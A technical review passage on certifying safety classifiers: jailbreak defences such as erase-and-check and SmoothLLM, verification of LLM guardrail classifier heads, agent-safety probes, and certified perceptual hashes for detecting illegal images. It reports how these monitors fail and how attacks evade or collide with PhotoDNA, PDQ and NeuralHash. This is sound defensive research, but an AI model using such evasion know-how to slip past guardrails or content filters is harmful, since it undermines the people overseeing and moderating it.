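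The result depends heavily on that tiny threshold. Suppose the program masks each token with probability 0.1 and the detector flags every copy of the original prompt. If someone changes r tokens, the detector must still flag at least 0.1^r of the copies, because the masks hide all the changes in that share. This minimum is 0.0001 for four tokens, which is above the threshold of 0.000046, but only 0.00001 for five, which is too low. In the experiments, raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average guarantee to zero.

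Chen, Wei and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts from another public test set, and they caution that this doesn't provide an independent estimate of the false-positive rate. The certificates also required a million altered copies of each prompt. A separate experiment, meant to represent text added to the end of a prompt, gave an average certificate of 6.41 tokens with Llama-3-8B. This figure counts replacements within a padded part of the prompt, not the length of an addition, so it shouldn't be compared with the 20 tokens of erase-and-check.

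SmoothLLM, an earlier voting defence, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds and assumes instead that the attack fails with at least a stated probability. This assumption is more believable, but the probability comes from experiments with known attacks, so a new attack could invalidate the guarantee.

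*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives a condition for certifying a vote between classes. Let q be the share of altered copies in which none of the attacker's changes remain. The theorem as printed requires the winning class to lead by more than 1 − 2q, which can't be sufficient. If q is 0.5, any lead would be enough, including 60% to 40%. But the attacker could flip every vote in the half of the copies that contain changes, and the other half might include all 40 points against the winning class and only 10 for it. That class would then lose 10% to 90%. The usual argument requires a lead of more than 2 − 2q, which in this example is more than 100 points, so no vote could be certified.

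### Convex classifiers

Erase-and-check obtains its guarantee by running an ordinary classifier many times. Pfrommer and colleagues instead build a classifier whose score is a convex function, which makes a one-sided guarantee easy to calculate. The graph of a convex function curves upwards like a bowl, so a line tangent to the graph never rises above it.

For example, a classifier might flag an input z when its score g(z) = z² − 1 is above 0, where inputs between −1 and 1 are harmless and those outside are harmful. At z = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the tangent line there reaches zero 8/6, or about 1.33, units to the left. The score never falls below this line, so every input within 1.33 of z = 3 is guaranteed to be flagged. This guarantee is conservative, since the true distance from z = 3 to the harmless region is 2.

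The same argument doesn't work for a harmless input, because showing that its score stays below zero requires an upper limit and the line gives only a lower one. At z = 0 the line is flat at −1, but the graph could rise above zero at any distance from that point. The design saves work by certifying only the harmful class.

With many input numbers, the line becomes a plane and the slope becomes a gradient. The full classifier also has a feature map, φ, which transforms the input before the convex function scores it. The certified radius is

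r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (L × s),

where L is the most that φ can stretch the distance between two inputs and s is the steepness of g at φ(x). A confident score gives a larger radius and a steep one gives a smaller radius. The formula works for several ways of measuring a change, such as the largest change to any one number or the sum of all the changes, as long as L and s use matching measures.

A convex score forces all harmless inputs into one region without dents or gaps, which real data may not fit. The feature map helps by letting the classifier draw more complicated boundaries. In their experiments, the researchers used a map that gives the convex part each input's difference from the average and the absolute size of that difference, which keeps L small. They made the rest of the network convex by allowing only non-negative weights after the first layer, apart from direct connections to the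 input. This works because adding convex functions with non-negative weights produces another convex function, and applying a ReLU keeps it convex.

Computing a certificate takes one forward pass through the network for the score and one backward pass for the gradient. Pfrommer (2023), in *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, an article about the paper, reports that this takes milliseconds, whereas randomised smoothing and interval methods take several seconds even on small networks. The certified radii were competitive with those of other methods when the researchers measured perturbations by summing the sizes of the changes to all the input numbers, and comparable under the other two measures they used.

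Spam motivated this work, but the experiments used malware, handwritten digits, shirts, and pictures of cats and dogs, so they provide no evidence about spam or abusive text. Training was also harder than the theory suggests. Pfrommer reports that a convex classifier without a feature map reached only 73.4% accuracy on the cat and dog pictures it was trained on, although the researchers had proved that a convex classifier could classify them all correctly. For text, the radius would most naturally be a distance between embeddings, which would bring back the embedding gap.

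### Rules that hold for every input

Each certificate discussed so far starts from a particular harmful input. A classifier may be certified on most of a test set and still fail on new material, which spammers keep producing. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) therefore prove rules that hold for every possible input.

The simplest rule is monotonicity. A score is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature, with everything else unchanged, can only move the score in one direction. For Twitter accounts, the researchers suggest that more followers should never make an account look more suspicious. New accounts with few followers are cheap, while followers cost money, so a spammer has to pay to improve the score through this feature. The proof guarantees that having fewer followers can't make an account look less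 suspicious, though a spammer may still evade the classifier by buying more.

They also define four other properties. Stability limits how much changing one feature can alter the score. High confidence requires that when the classifier is, for example, 98% sure an input is malicious, an attacker can't get it classified as benign by changing only features that are very easy to change. Redundancy divides such features into groups and requires an attacker to change something in every group to reverse a confident verdict. The last property limits how much the score can move when all features change slightly. High confidence and redundancy protect only malicious verdicts, while the other two apply in both directions.

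To make these proofs possible, Chen, Liao and colleagues use a classifier made of if-then rules, each of which adds a number to the score. One of their examples detects websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run many background processes, so more processes should never lower the score. The verifier searches for two websites that differ only in this feature and violate the rule. In the example it finds one with a single process that scores higher than another with three. The training program then adds the constraint

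score with one process ≤ score with three processes,

adjusts the classifier and runs the verifier again. It keeps all earlier constraints and continues until the verifier proves that no violation exists. The procedure always ends, but it can end in failure if no adjustment satisfies every constraint.

The researchers trained a detector of Twitter spam accounts to satisfy all five properties. Compared with a standard classifier that satisfied none, its true positive rate (recall) was 5.4% lower and its false positive rate 0.1% higher. The detector therefore flagged only slightly more legitimate users, but it missed more spam from accounts that weren't trying to evade it. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many spammers would otherwise exploit the features that are easy to change.

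The detector looks at facts such as an account's age and number of followers, and it is fairly easy to say which values should count as suspicious. A text classifier could get a similar guarantee by adding up a harm score for each word and allowing no negative scores. Adding text of any length could then never lower the total, and the program would need one check instead of 21. But the classifier could no longer use "portrait" as evidence that "shoot" is meant harmlessly.

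## Can a harmful region be defined and verified inside the model?

A proof about text has to cover a huge number of word sequences and follow them through the whole network. Kezins and colleagues avoid both tasks by starting the proof just before the classifier's last step. They run known harmful prompts through a guardrail classifier, record the list of numbers the network produces for each prompt at that point, and enclose these lists in a geometric shape. Then they check whether the last step flags every point in the shape. This check is exact and almost instant, even for a model with eight billion parameters, but it is only useful if the shape contains the harmful texts people will send and few harmless ones.

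### One corner is enough

A transformer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token of a prompt. The classifiers in this study base their decision on a single vector from the last layer, which belongs to the final token in GPT-2 and Llama and to the initial token in BERT. By that stage the vector reflects the whole prompt. The classification head multiplies each of its d numbers by a weight and adds up the results and a bias, b. It then puts the total, z, through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any total into a score between 0 and 1:

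z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The region is a box, which sets a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i for each number x_i. The lowest total in the box is

z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b.

As in interval bound propagation, the verifier takes each number's lower limit where its weight is positive and its upper limit where its weight is negative. The numbers in a box vary independently, so these choices pick out one corner of the box. The score rises with the weighted sum, so it is lowest at that corner. If the score there is above τ, the classifier flags every point in the box. If not, the corner is a counterexample, so the verifier never returns "unknown". The head is the last layer, so no later layer can loosen the limits.

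For example, take a head with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. The box allows the first number to range from 0.5 to 1.5 and the second from −1 to 0.5. The worst corner is (0.5, 0.5), where

z_min = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

This corresponds to a score of 0.50, so the box is certified at τ = 0.48. If the second upper limit rises to 0.7, z_min falls to −0.2 and the score falls to 0.45, so the box is no longer certified.

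A single additional prompt can enlarge the box in this way, even if the classifier handles that prompt well. For example, a prompt at (1.5, 0.7) scores 0.86, but stretching the box to include it also brings in the corner (0.5, 0.7), where there may be no prompt.

### Fitting the boxes

Kezins and colleagues reduce this empty space by rotating the box, a technique from a tool by Casadio and colleagues. They use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the directions in which the vectors vary most, and align the sides of the box with those directions. They apply the same rotation to the head's weights, so every point keeps its exact score.

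Suppose the harmful vectors lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and the head computes x₁ − x₂ + 1, then applies a sigmoid to get a score. Every point on the segment has a total of 1 and a score of 0.73. An upright box around the segment also contains (0, 2), which scores only 0.27, so the box fails at τ = 0.48. A box turned by 45 degrees can shrink to the segment itself, so it passes.

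They also try several smaller boxes. HDBSCAN, a clustering program, finds dense groups of vectors without being given the number of groups, and leaves out isolated vectors. Each group gets its own box. The program compares vectors by cosine distance, which depends only on their direction. The head's total also depends on their length, so one group can contain both prompts that the classifier flags confidently and prompts that it barely flags.

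### Every box fails

The researchers trained their own classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B on AEGIS 2.0, a dataset for training guardrails. To define harm, they used 10,000 harmful records from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech that is often implicit, along with 100 harmless ones. They first drew boxes around 9,900 of the harmful records and tested how well the boxes captured the remaining 100 harmful records. They used all 10,000 for verification.

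Each classifier had two thresholds. The "optimal" one maximizes the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The "pessimistic" one is the lowest score among 100 harmful test records, so the classifier misses none of them.

Verification returned SAT for all three classifiers at both thresholds, for single boxes and for sets of boxes. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the classifiers have "safety holes" and that red-teaming cannot replace verification.

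However, they also ran the classifiers on the 10,000 harmful records, and the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below both thresholds. A single box contains every record used to build it, so verifying these boxes had to return SAT. At the pessimistic threshold, this result follows from the definitions, since the threshold equals the score of a record in the box and a point passes only if it scores higher.

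The researchers present the low scores as confirmation that the SAT results are not just a product of loose boxes. The scores do confirm that the classifiers miss real hate speech, but they also mean that ordinary testing finds the same failures and supplies the text as well. The two examples in the paper are lists of stereotypes, one about women and one about Chinese people, each followed by a rambling machine-written continuation. A developer could add such records to the training data straight away, whereas a corner of a box is only a list of numbers.

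The SAT results for sets of boxes are harder to interpret. HDBSCAN may have left the low-scoring records outside every box, in which case those records can't explain the result. The paper also gives only one answer for each set, so a reader can't tell whether one box failed or all of them did. The share of harmful records that lie in boxes that pass would be more useful.

### Would a better classifier have passed?

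Even a classifier that flagged all 10,000 records would probably have failed the test, because the test includes the worst corner, where every number in the vector has its worst possible value. Real prompts rarely have such vectors. As an invented example, suppose a vector has 4,096 numbers, and each independently raises or lowers z by up to 0.01. The totals for real prompts would have a standard deviation of about 0.37, while the worst corner would lower z by 41, about 110 standard deviations. In a real model, some numbers matter more than others and rotation reduces the effect, but it still grows quickly with the length of the vector.

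Earlier results were similar. Casadio and colleagues represented chatbot-identity questions and medical queries with only 30 numbers per sentence, but could not verify a box around all the sentences of a class. When they split a class into between 50 and 250 boxes, they verified at most about 4%. With tiny boxes around single sentences, they verified 89% and 98%, but these boxes contained only 2% and 0.1% of new variants of the sentences. Some of the failures may be due to loose bounds, since their networks had a hidden layer. But the verifier was always likely to return SAT for a box around thousands of varied records.

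A tighter shape would not fix the method. The tightest convex shape is the convex hull, which consists of the known vectors and all their weighted averages. Casadio and colleagues rejected it because constructing it takes too much computation when vectors are long. With a head like this one, however, the hull doesn't need to be constructed. The total z of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the individual totals, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Verifying the whole hull therefore only requires scoring the 10,000 prompts and checking the minimum.

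For this type of head, verifying the convex hull, the tightest convex shape, is therefore the same as ordinary testing. A developer can learn more from verifying a box only because the box also includes points outside the hull. Whether that extra information matters depends on which texts, if any, have vectors at those points.

### What is in the box?

GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the held-out harmful records, but also 44 of the 100 harmless records. The researchers report a precision of 56% because they define precision as the share of harmless records that stay outside the box. Under the usual definition, the share of records inside the box that are harmful, precision would be about 65%.

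At least 44 of the 100 harmless records lie inside the "harmful" box, but the GPT-2 classifier flags only 25 of the 100 at its optimal threshold. At least 19 harmless records are therefore inside the box and correctly classified, and the verifier counts each of them as a violation. If the box had passed verification, the classifier would have been guaranteed to wrongly flag at least 44 harmless records. The specification is clearly at fault here, regardless of how good the classifier is.

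Smaller boxes helped GPT-2 only a little. Precision rose to about 65%, but the share of new harmful records inside the boxes fell to about 61%. BERT's boxes kept out nearly all the harmless records. Casadio and colleagues define "embedding error" as the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. With one of the embedding models they studied, it was below 0.1% for boxes around the variants of a single sentence.

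Llama's single box, by contrast, excluded most of the harmless records, with a precision of 89%, but captured only 23% of new harmful ones. Splitting it into several boxes raised that share to at most 28% and lowered precision to about 64%. Kezins and colleagues infer that the larger model's representations of harm are spread over a very large area.

The length of the vector can explain most of this without any difference in how the models represent harm. If a new record comes from the same source as 9,900 others, the chance that it has the highest or lowest value for a given number in the vector is 2/9,901, or about 0.02%. One such value puts the record outside the box. Llama's vector has 4,096 numbers, so the box should miss about 56% of new records if the numbers vary independently, and at most 83% if they don't. It missed 77%. For a vector of 768 numbers, the length in the standard versions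 of BERT and GPT-2, the same calculation gives 14% and at most 16%. GPT-2's box missed 17%, which is about as close as 100 test records would allow.

So the 23% is weak evidence about how Llama organises harmful text, but it does show that the box is a poor specification. Kezins and colleagues list the problem of long vectors among their limitations and acknowledge that their boxes cover only the kinds of harm in the records used to build them. A classifier that passed this test would have no certificate for self-harm, privacy violations or weapons.

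### Probabilities instead of boxes

The researchers also describe the harmful vectors with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of bell-shaped distributions. This replaces the demand that every point pass with an estimate of how many do. Each component c has a weight π_c, a mean vector μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how the numbers vary together. The head adds up weighted numbers, so z also has a bell-shaped distribution within each component, with

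mean m_c = w·μ_c + b and variance s_c² = wᵀΣ_c w.

The threshold τ corresponds to a total of ln(τ / (1 − τ)), which is about −0.08 for τ = 0.48. The estimated share of harmful inputs above the threshold is

P = Σ π_c [1 − Φ((ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − m_c) / s_c)],

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a.

The table compares this share, which the researchers call certified coverage, with the classifiers' results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test records. The number of harmless records flagged follows from the paper's precision and recall.

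| Classifier and threshold | Harmful records flagged | Harmless records flagged | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, optimal (0.48) | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT, pessimistic (0.13) | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2, optimal (0.37) | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2, pessimistic (0.15) | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama, both (0.80) | 100 | 3 | 80% |

BERT's coverage of 55% is hard to reconcile with the 86 harmful records it flagged. The harmful test records come from the same collection as those used to fit the mixture. If the test records were a random sample, the true share of harmful records that BERT flags would very probably be between 78% and 92%.

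This is probably because a bell curve describes BERT's scores badly. BERT's mixture has only one component, so the mean and variance of z are those of the 10,000 totals, and fitting the mixture in hundreds of dimensions doesn't change the result. Suppose that 86 of 100 harmful prompts score 0.54 and the other 14 score 0.24. At a threshold of 0.48, the classifier catches 86% of them. But a bell curve with the same mean and variance puts only 55% above 0.48 and practically 100% above 0.13, which are the figures reported for BERT. The real scores are surely less tidy, but a cluster just above the threshold and a tail below it would produce this result.

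Kezins and colleagues attribute the drop to a "sparsely populated safety margin". The two percentages suggest instead that many scores are crowded around the optimal threshold, so a small change in τ has a large effect. Both percentages can be right only if the fitted curve is centred almost exactly on that threshold, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.75 in z. The researchers had already scored all 10,000 records and could have settled the matter by counting how many were above 0.48.

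Llama's coverage also looks too low. If only 80% of harmful records scored above 0.80, the chance that 100 random ones would all do so would be about one in five billion. A full covariance matrix for Llama would contain about 8.4 million different values, far too many to estimate from 10,000 records. The researchers therefore used a diagonal matrix, which ignores how the numbers vary together.

Ignoring correlation can change the answer considerably. In the earlier example with weights 2 and −1, suppose the harmful vectors are centred on (1, −0.25) and each number has a standard deviation of 0.5. At τ = 0.48, 95% of the vectors pass if the two numbers are uncorrelated, 99.7% if their correlation is 0.8, and 90% if it is −0.8. A diagonal covariance matrix gives 95% in all three cases because it treats the numbers as uncorrelated.

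The pessimistic threshold raises BERT's coverage to 100%, but BERT then flags 59 of the 100 harmless records instead of six, and GPT-2 flags 83. The threshold can also still miss harmful records. The 100% is a rounded estimate from the bell curve, and one of the known harmful records scores 0.070 with BERT, well below the 0.13 threshold. When a developer sets a threshold at the lowest of 100 harmful scores, about one in 101 new harmful records should score below it, or about 98 of the other 9,900 records.

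Counting successes and failures gives a sounder probabilistic guarantee because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a prompt using Clopper–Pearson intervals, which convert these counts into limits on the true rate. The range of 78% to 92% for BERT is an interval of this kind. With 10,000 random records and the same success rate, it would be less than two percentage points wide. It would still apply only to harmful inputs similar to those in the sample, as the mixture does.

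### From the last layer back to the text

The proof leaves out the transformer, which does nearly all the interpretation of a prompt. A head of this kind is already known to flag the vectors on one side of a flat boundary, where z is above a fixed number. The box check establishes whether a box is entirely on that side, but not where the transformer will put a reworded prompt. If the new vector is outside the box, the certificate doesn't apply, even if the wording has barely changed and a person would see no difference in meaning.

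A SAT answer is also hard to translate into text, although a point that comes from a real prompt does, in principle, identify that prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. Kezins and colleagues call it "fundamentally impossible" to turn a point in the box back into a prompt, which is too strong for points that come from a real prompt.

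Nobody in this line of work has shown how to recover a prompt efficiently from a single token's vector. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm needs the vectors for every token in the prompt, and they leave the single-vector case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of GPT-2, also starts from the vectors for every token.

Usually no prompt can be recovered from the corner that the verifier returns, because of the embedding gap, which means that almost no point in a box belongs to a prompt. A real prompt might have a vector near the corner and a similarly low score, but the verifier provides no evidence of this. An auditor who receives only the SAT answer can't tell a serious flaw from a corner with no real prompt nearby. The low-scoring ToxiGen records are therefore much better evidence against these three classifiers than the formal result.

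### Where the check could still help

The one-corner check takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. All the experiments, including training the classifiers, took about four GPU hours. The formula also applies to classifiers other than the three in the study.

Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guardrail model from Meta, is one example. According to *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), it compares the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe" and uses a threshold of 0.5. This looks different from a sigmoid, but if the model gives the two words totals s and u, the probability of "unsafe" is

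e^u / (e^u + e^s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − s))).

That is a sigmoid with u − s in place of z. A developer can subtract the weights for "safe" from those for "unsafe" and check the same corner, as long as the box describes the vector that the model multiplies by these weights.

Probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal vectors as input, have the same form. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes one that uses a weighted sum and a sigmoid to estimate whether a sequence of actions by an AI agent is unsafe. Another version averages several probes. Each probe may have its lowest score at a different corner of the region, so the average of these lowest scores is a valid lower limit but may be too low. A failed check would then no longer prove that there is a violation.

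Other classifiers draw a boundary around safe text instead. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) builds on a method that learns several linear limits and treats a prompt as safe only if its vector, after a further transformation, satisfies all of them. A harmful box in that transformed space is certain to be flagged if one limit excludes the whole box. The developer can again check this at a single corner. If the whole box is excluded only by several limits together, it will still be flagged, but this check won't prove it.

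A developer could also use the check during training. Casadio and colleagues trained networks on the worst points they could find inside boxes built from altered versions of each sentence. On the questions about whether a chatbot is human, the share of boxes based on changed words that they could verify rose from 12% to 45%, while test accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 92.4%. Together, these boxes contained 48% of new variants, so they were far better specifications than the tiny boxes.

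Kezins and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers in this way. With their type of head, finding the worst point takes one sum, so it would add little computation to training. If the developer changes only the head, the vectors do not change and the old boxes remain valid. If the transformer changes too, the developer must rerun the harmful prompts and draw new boxes. A proof about text would also have to show that the transformer keeps every permitted rewording inside a certified box. That would require calculating limits through all the layers that this method skips.

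## Can image matching for illegal material be certified?

An image-matching system works from a fixed list of known pictures, so its developer doesn't have to guess what future harmful inputs will look like. Image matching also avoids the embedding gap that complicates proofs about text. These advantages have let researchers certify a whole network, from the pixels to the final code. The proofs are strong for small pixel changes to a listed picture, but there is much less proof that harmless pictures won't match.

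### From a picture to a match

Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* gives a simple example of a perceptual hash, a 25-digit code that records whether each part of a picture is brighter or darker than the average. To illustrate matching with a nine-digit version, suppose a program divides a listed picture into nine blocks with brightness values of 200, 180, 60, 156, 118, 42, 128, 90 and 70, on a scale from 0 to 255. The average is 116, so writing 1 for each brighter block and 0 for each darker one gives the code 110 110 100.

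When a user uploads a picture, the program computes its code in the same way, counts the digits that differ from each code on the list, and reports a match if the count is at or below a limit. Suppose the limit is 2:

- A compressed copy with the code 110 100 100 differs in one digit, so it matches.
- An altered copy with the code 010 100 000 differs in three, so it doesn't match. This is evasion.
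- A harmless holiday photograph with the code 110 010 101 differs in two, so it matches. This is a collision.

Nine digits are far too few for real use. Of the 512 possible codes, 46 are within two digits of the listed one, so a picture with a random code would match 9% of the time.

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, describes a picture with 144 numbers, or 1,152 binary digits. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, PhotoDNA's users include hundreds of technology companies, all of Microsoft's services and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Meta built PDQ to find prohibited content on Facebook and elsewhere, and released it as open-source software in 2019. PDQ shrinks a picture, extracts 256 values that describe its broad pattern of light and dark, and turns each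 into a 1 or a 0 by comparing it with their median. Apple designed NeuralHash, a neural network that produces a code of 96 binary digits, to check photographs that users upload to iCloud. Apple withdrew that plan after criticism, but NeuralHash is still on its devices and Apple hasn't disclosed what it does there.

### What the certificate states

Write f(x) for the code of a listed picture x, D for the distance between two codes, and Δ for the limit. A certificate against evasion proves that

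D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ≤ Δ

for every change δ that alters no pixel by more than ε. For an unrelated picture u, a certificate against collision proves that

D(f(x), f(u + δ)) > Δ

for every such change. Both are necessary, because a program that gave every picture the same code would satisfy the first.

If ε is 8 for the nine-block picture, each block's value can change by at most 8, and so can the average, so a digit can change only if its block is within 16 of the average. Only the blocks at 118 and 128 are that close, so at most two digits can change and the picture is certified.

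If ε is 16, the block at 90 is also close enough to the average, so the count allows three changes. The proof fails, although evasion is still impossible. The average would have to drop by less than 4 for the block at 128 to end up below it, and by more than 10 for the block at 90 to end up above it. The two blocks therefore cannot both change, but the bound is too loose to rule this out.

Because the list is fixed, an organisation that holds the original pictures could run the verifier on each of them and learn which entries can be certified. Hate speech moderators can't do this because they have no complete list of harmful posts.

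### How CertPHash is trained

In *CertPHash*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the first certified perceptual hash. Their verifier needs a neural network, so they trained networks to imitate the codes of PhotoDNA and PDQ. The certificates apply to these networks, not to the programs platforms run today. To get the guarantee, an operator would have to switch to the new network and recompute the list of codes from the original pictures.

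Training minimises the sum

L = L_evasion + λ L_collision + μ L_func.

L_evasion is an upper limit on how far the worst permitted change can move the network's code from the code it is supposed to imitate. L_collision computes a lower limit on the distance between the codes of different pictures in the same training batch after the worst permitted changes, and adds a penalty if this limit is below Δ. L_func keeps the limits inside the network narrow, and the researchers phased it out during training. For photographs, they set λ to 1 and μ to 0.5, and raised ε gradually from zero to its target over 80 of the 160 passes through the data. They also randomly rotated, cropped, flipped, recoloured and compressed training pictures to teach the network to tolerate ordinary edits.

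The check for evasion used α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation. The PhotoDNA version adds up the differences in all 144 numbers and reports a match if the total is at most 1,800, an average of 12.5 per number. If the verifier shows that no number can move by more than 12, the total is at most 1,728 and the picture is certified.

### Certified rates against evasion

The main test used 10,000 everyday photographs from the public COCO collection, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The table shows the share of photographs for which the PhotoDNA version was certified against evasion. An ε of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to about 3% of the range from black to white.

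| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.40% | 57.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| On simulated attacks (8/255) | 99.96% | 97.44% | 40.66% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash (1/255) | 100% | 100% | 93.93% | 79.51% |
| CertPHash (8/255) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 0.01% for the network trained on simulated attacks doesn't mean that someone could evade it with almost every picture, because the verifier can't always prove robustness that exists, and that network wasn't trained to be easy to verify. But CertPHash was more robust in practice as well as easier to certify. When Yang and colleagues attacked the networks with changes of up to roughly 9/255, they evaded the ordinary one with 89% of pictures, the one trained on simulated attacks with 69%, and CertPHash with 1%.

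The measured loss of ordinary performance was small. The researchers used ROC-AUC, the probability that an edited copy ranks closer to its original than an unrelated picture does, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Across 16 kinds of ordinary edit, CertPHash averaged 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash. However, the 0.98 comes from the network trained at 1/255, not the one that achieved the 100% at 8/255. In a separate comparison of training levels, the share of edited copies recognised hardly changed as ε rose, while false matches increased slightly at 4/255 and 8/255. CertPHash also had the advantage of training on many of the edits in the test.

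Yang and colleagues used legal explicit pictures in place of child abuse material, which researchers generally can't lawfully hold. They trained on 50,000 of these and 50,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, then tested on 6,000 of each. At 8/255, CertPHash was certified against evasion for all 6,000 explicit pictures. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.911, compared with 0.914 for the version trained at 1/255 and 0.802 for NeuralHash. The experiment tested only whether the network recognises an edited copy of a picture it has a code for, so it provides no evidence that the network would recognise other explicit pictures.

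Certified training on COCO took about six hours on one graphics processor, five times as long as ordinary training. Producing a code afterwards takes no more computation than with an ordinary network of the same size.

### The weaker guarantee against collision

The reported certified no-collision rate of 95.41%, at a distance limit of 90, comes from a much easier setting. Yang and colleagues could compute it only for the PDQ version, on a four-layer network that processes handwritten digits, because the verifier couldn't handle larger networks for this task. The verifier works backwards from a code to a range that contains every picture with a similar code. Two digits pass if their ranges don't overlap.

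To make this feasible, the researchers searched only pictures within 96 brightness steps of the starting digit at every pixel. An unrelated picture will often differ from a listed one by more than that at some pixel, which would put it outside the range even if the codes matched. Two digits that differ by more than 192 steps at any pixel would also pass automatically, whatever the network computed. Handwritten strokes on a plain background often differ that much, so it is hard to see why the networks without certified training scored 0%. The 95% is therefore weak evidence of how often an unrelated photograph would match a listed one.

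Attacks give a better idea of the risk. They produced collisions for 21% of digit pairs with changes of about 13/255, not far above the certified level. On COCO, certified training gave little extra protection. Attacks with changes of about 26/255 succeeded for 19% of pairs, compared with 22% for the network trained on simulated attacks. In the test with faces and explicit pictures, the collision rate rose from 0.04% with changes of 16/255 to 21% with changes of 32/255.

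A higher distance limit makes evasion harder and the certificate easier to obtain, but it also matches more harmless pictures. Yang and colleagues used a limit of 90 of PDQ's 256 digits, while documentation for a PDQ program on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, lists a recommended limit of 31. If codes were random, two unrelated pictures would be within 90 digits of each other about once in 850,000 comparisons, and within 31 digits less than once in 10^37. Real codes aren't random, so the true rates are higher.

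### RD-PHash

Jiang, Sun and colleagues argue in *RD-PHash* that the PDQ version of CertPHash gains its robustness partly by making codes too similar. They measured how evenly each digit splits between 0 and 1 across 1,000 photographs, on a scale where 1 is an even split and 0 means the digit never changes. Original PDQ scored 1.00, while CertPHash scored 0.50 when trained at the lower of two robustness levels and 0.43 at the higher.

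A score of 0.43 implies that two random photographs differ in at most 55 of 256 digits on average. At the distance limit of 90 that Yang and colleagues used, more than a third of all pairs would then have to match, which is a serious problem. The near-zero false-match rates they report on photographs come from their PhotoDNA version, so both results can be correct.

Jiang and colleagues' own method, RD-PHash, changes one step in PDQ and in pHash, an older function of the same type. Most of the values that these functions turn into digits lie close to the cut-off, so the digits flip easily. RD-PHash applies a fixed random rotation to the values before the cut-off, which preserves the sum of their squares but spreads it more evenly among them. For example, if two values are 10 and 0.1 and the cut-off is 0, a small change can push the second below it. After a 45-degree rotation, the values are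 about 7.1 and 7.0, and neither is close to the cut-off.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, RD-PHash tolerated cropping and rotation better than the original functions and CertPHash. CertPHash became less reliable as brightness and contrast increased. Under attack, RD-PHash reduced the number of flipped digits by up to 71%. The attack tests used 400 pictures and covered only evasion. Jiang and colleagues leave formal certification to future work.

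Some of the same researchers have since added a certificate to existing hashes. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, apply randomised smoothing to comparisons between noisy copies of the two pictures. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of the comparisons match, the certified radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and p = 99.9%, R is about 0.31. They report radii of about 0.3 for eight neural hashes. This radius limits the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, on a scale where black to white is 1. Spread evenly over a 64-by-64 colour picture, 0.3 is less than one brightness step out of 255 per value.

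The method also adds an invisible protective change to each picture before its owner publishes it. This may suit a photographer, but illegal pictures are already circulating when an organisation lists them. The vote also needs noisy copies of the listed picture, and a platform normally holds only the picture's code. The organisation with the originals could supply the codes of many noisy copies, but this would make the list much longer.

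### Why studies of current systems disagree

Platforms use uncertified systems, and researchers disagree about how easily these fail. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) found them highly vulnerable in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, but Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that they are notably robust. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (USENIX Security 2026) found collisions between unaltered pictures.

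| | Jain and colleagues | Madden and colleagues | Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | PDQ and simpler functions | PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash | PhotoDNA, NeuralHash |
| Aim | Evasion | Evasion, or a match with a chosen picture | Any two different pictures that match |
| Codes computed | Up to 8 million per picture | Up to 5,000 per picture | About 25,000 to 131,000 in total |
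| Distortion | As small as possible, without a fixed cap | Capped at 0.1 | None |
| Result | Over 99.9% evaded | Evaded: PDQ 1%, NeuralHash 28%, PhotoDNA 92%. Chosen matches: 0% | Exact collisions in NeuralHash, near-collisions in PhotoDNA |

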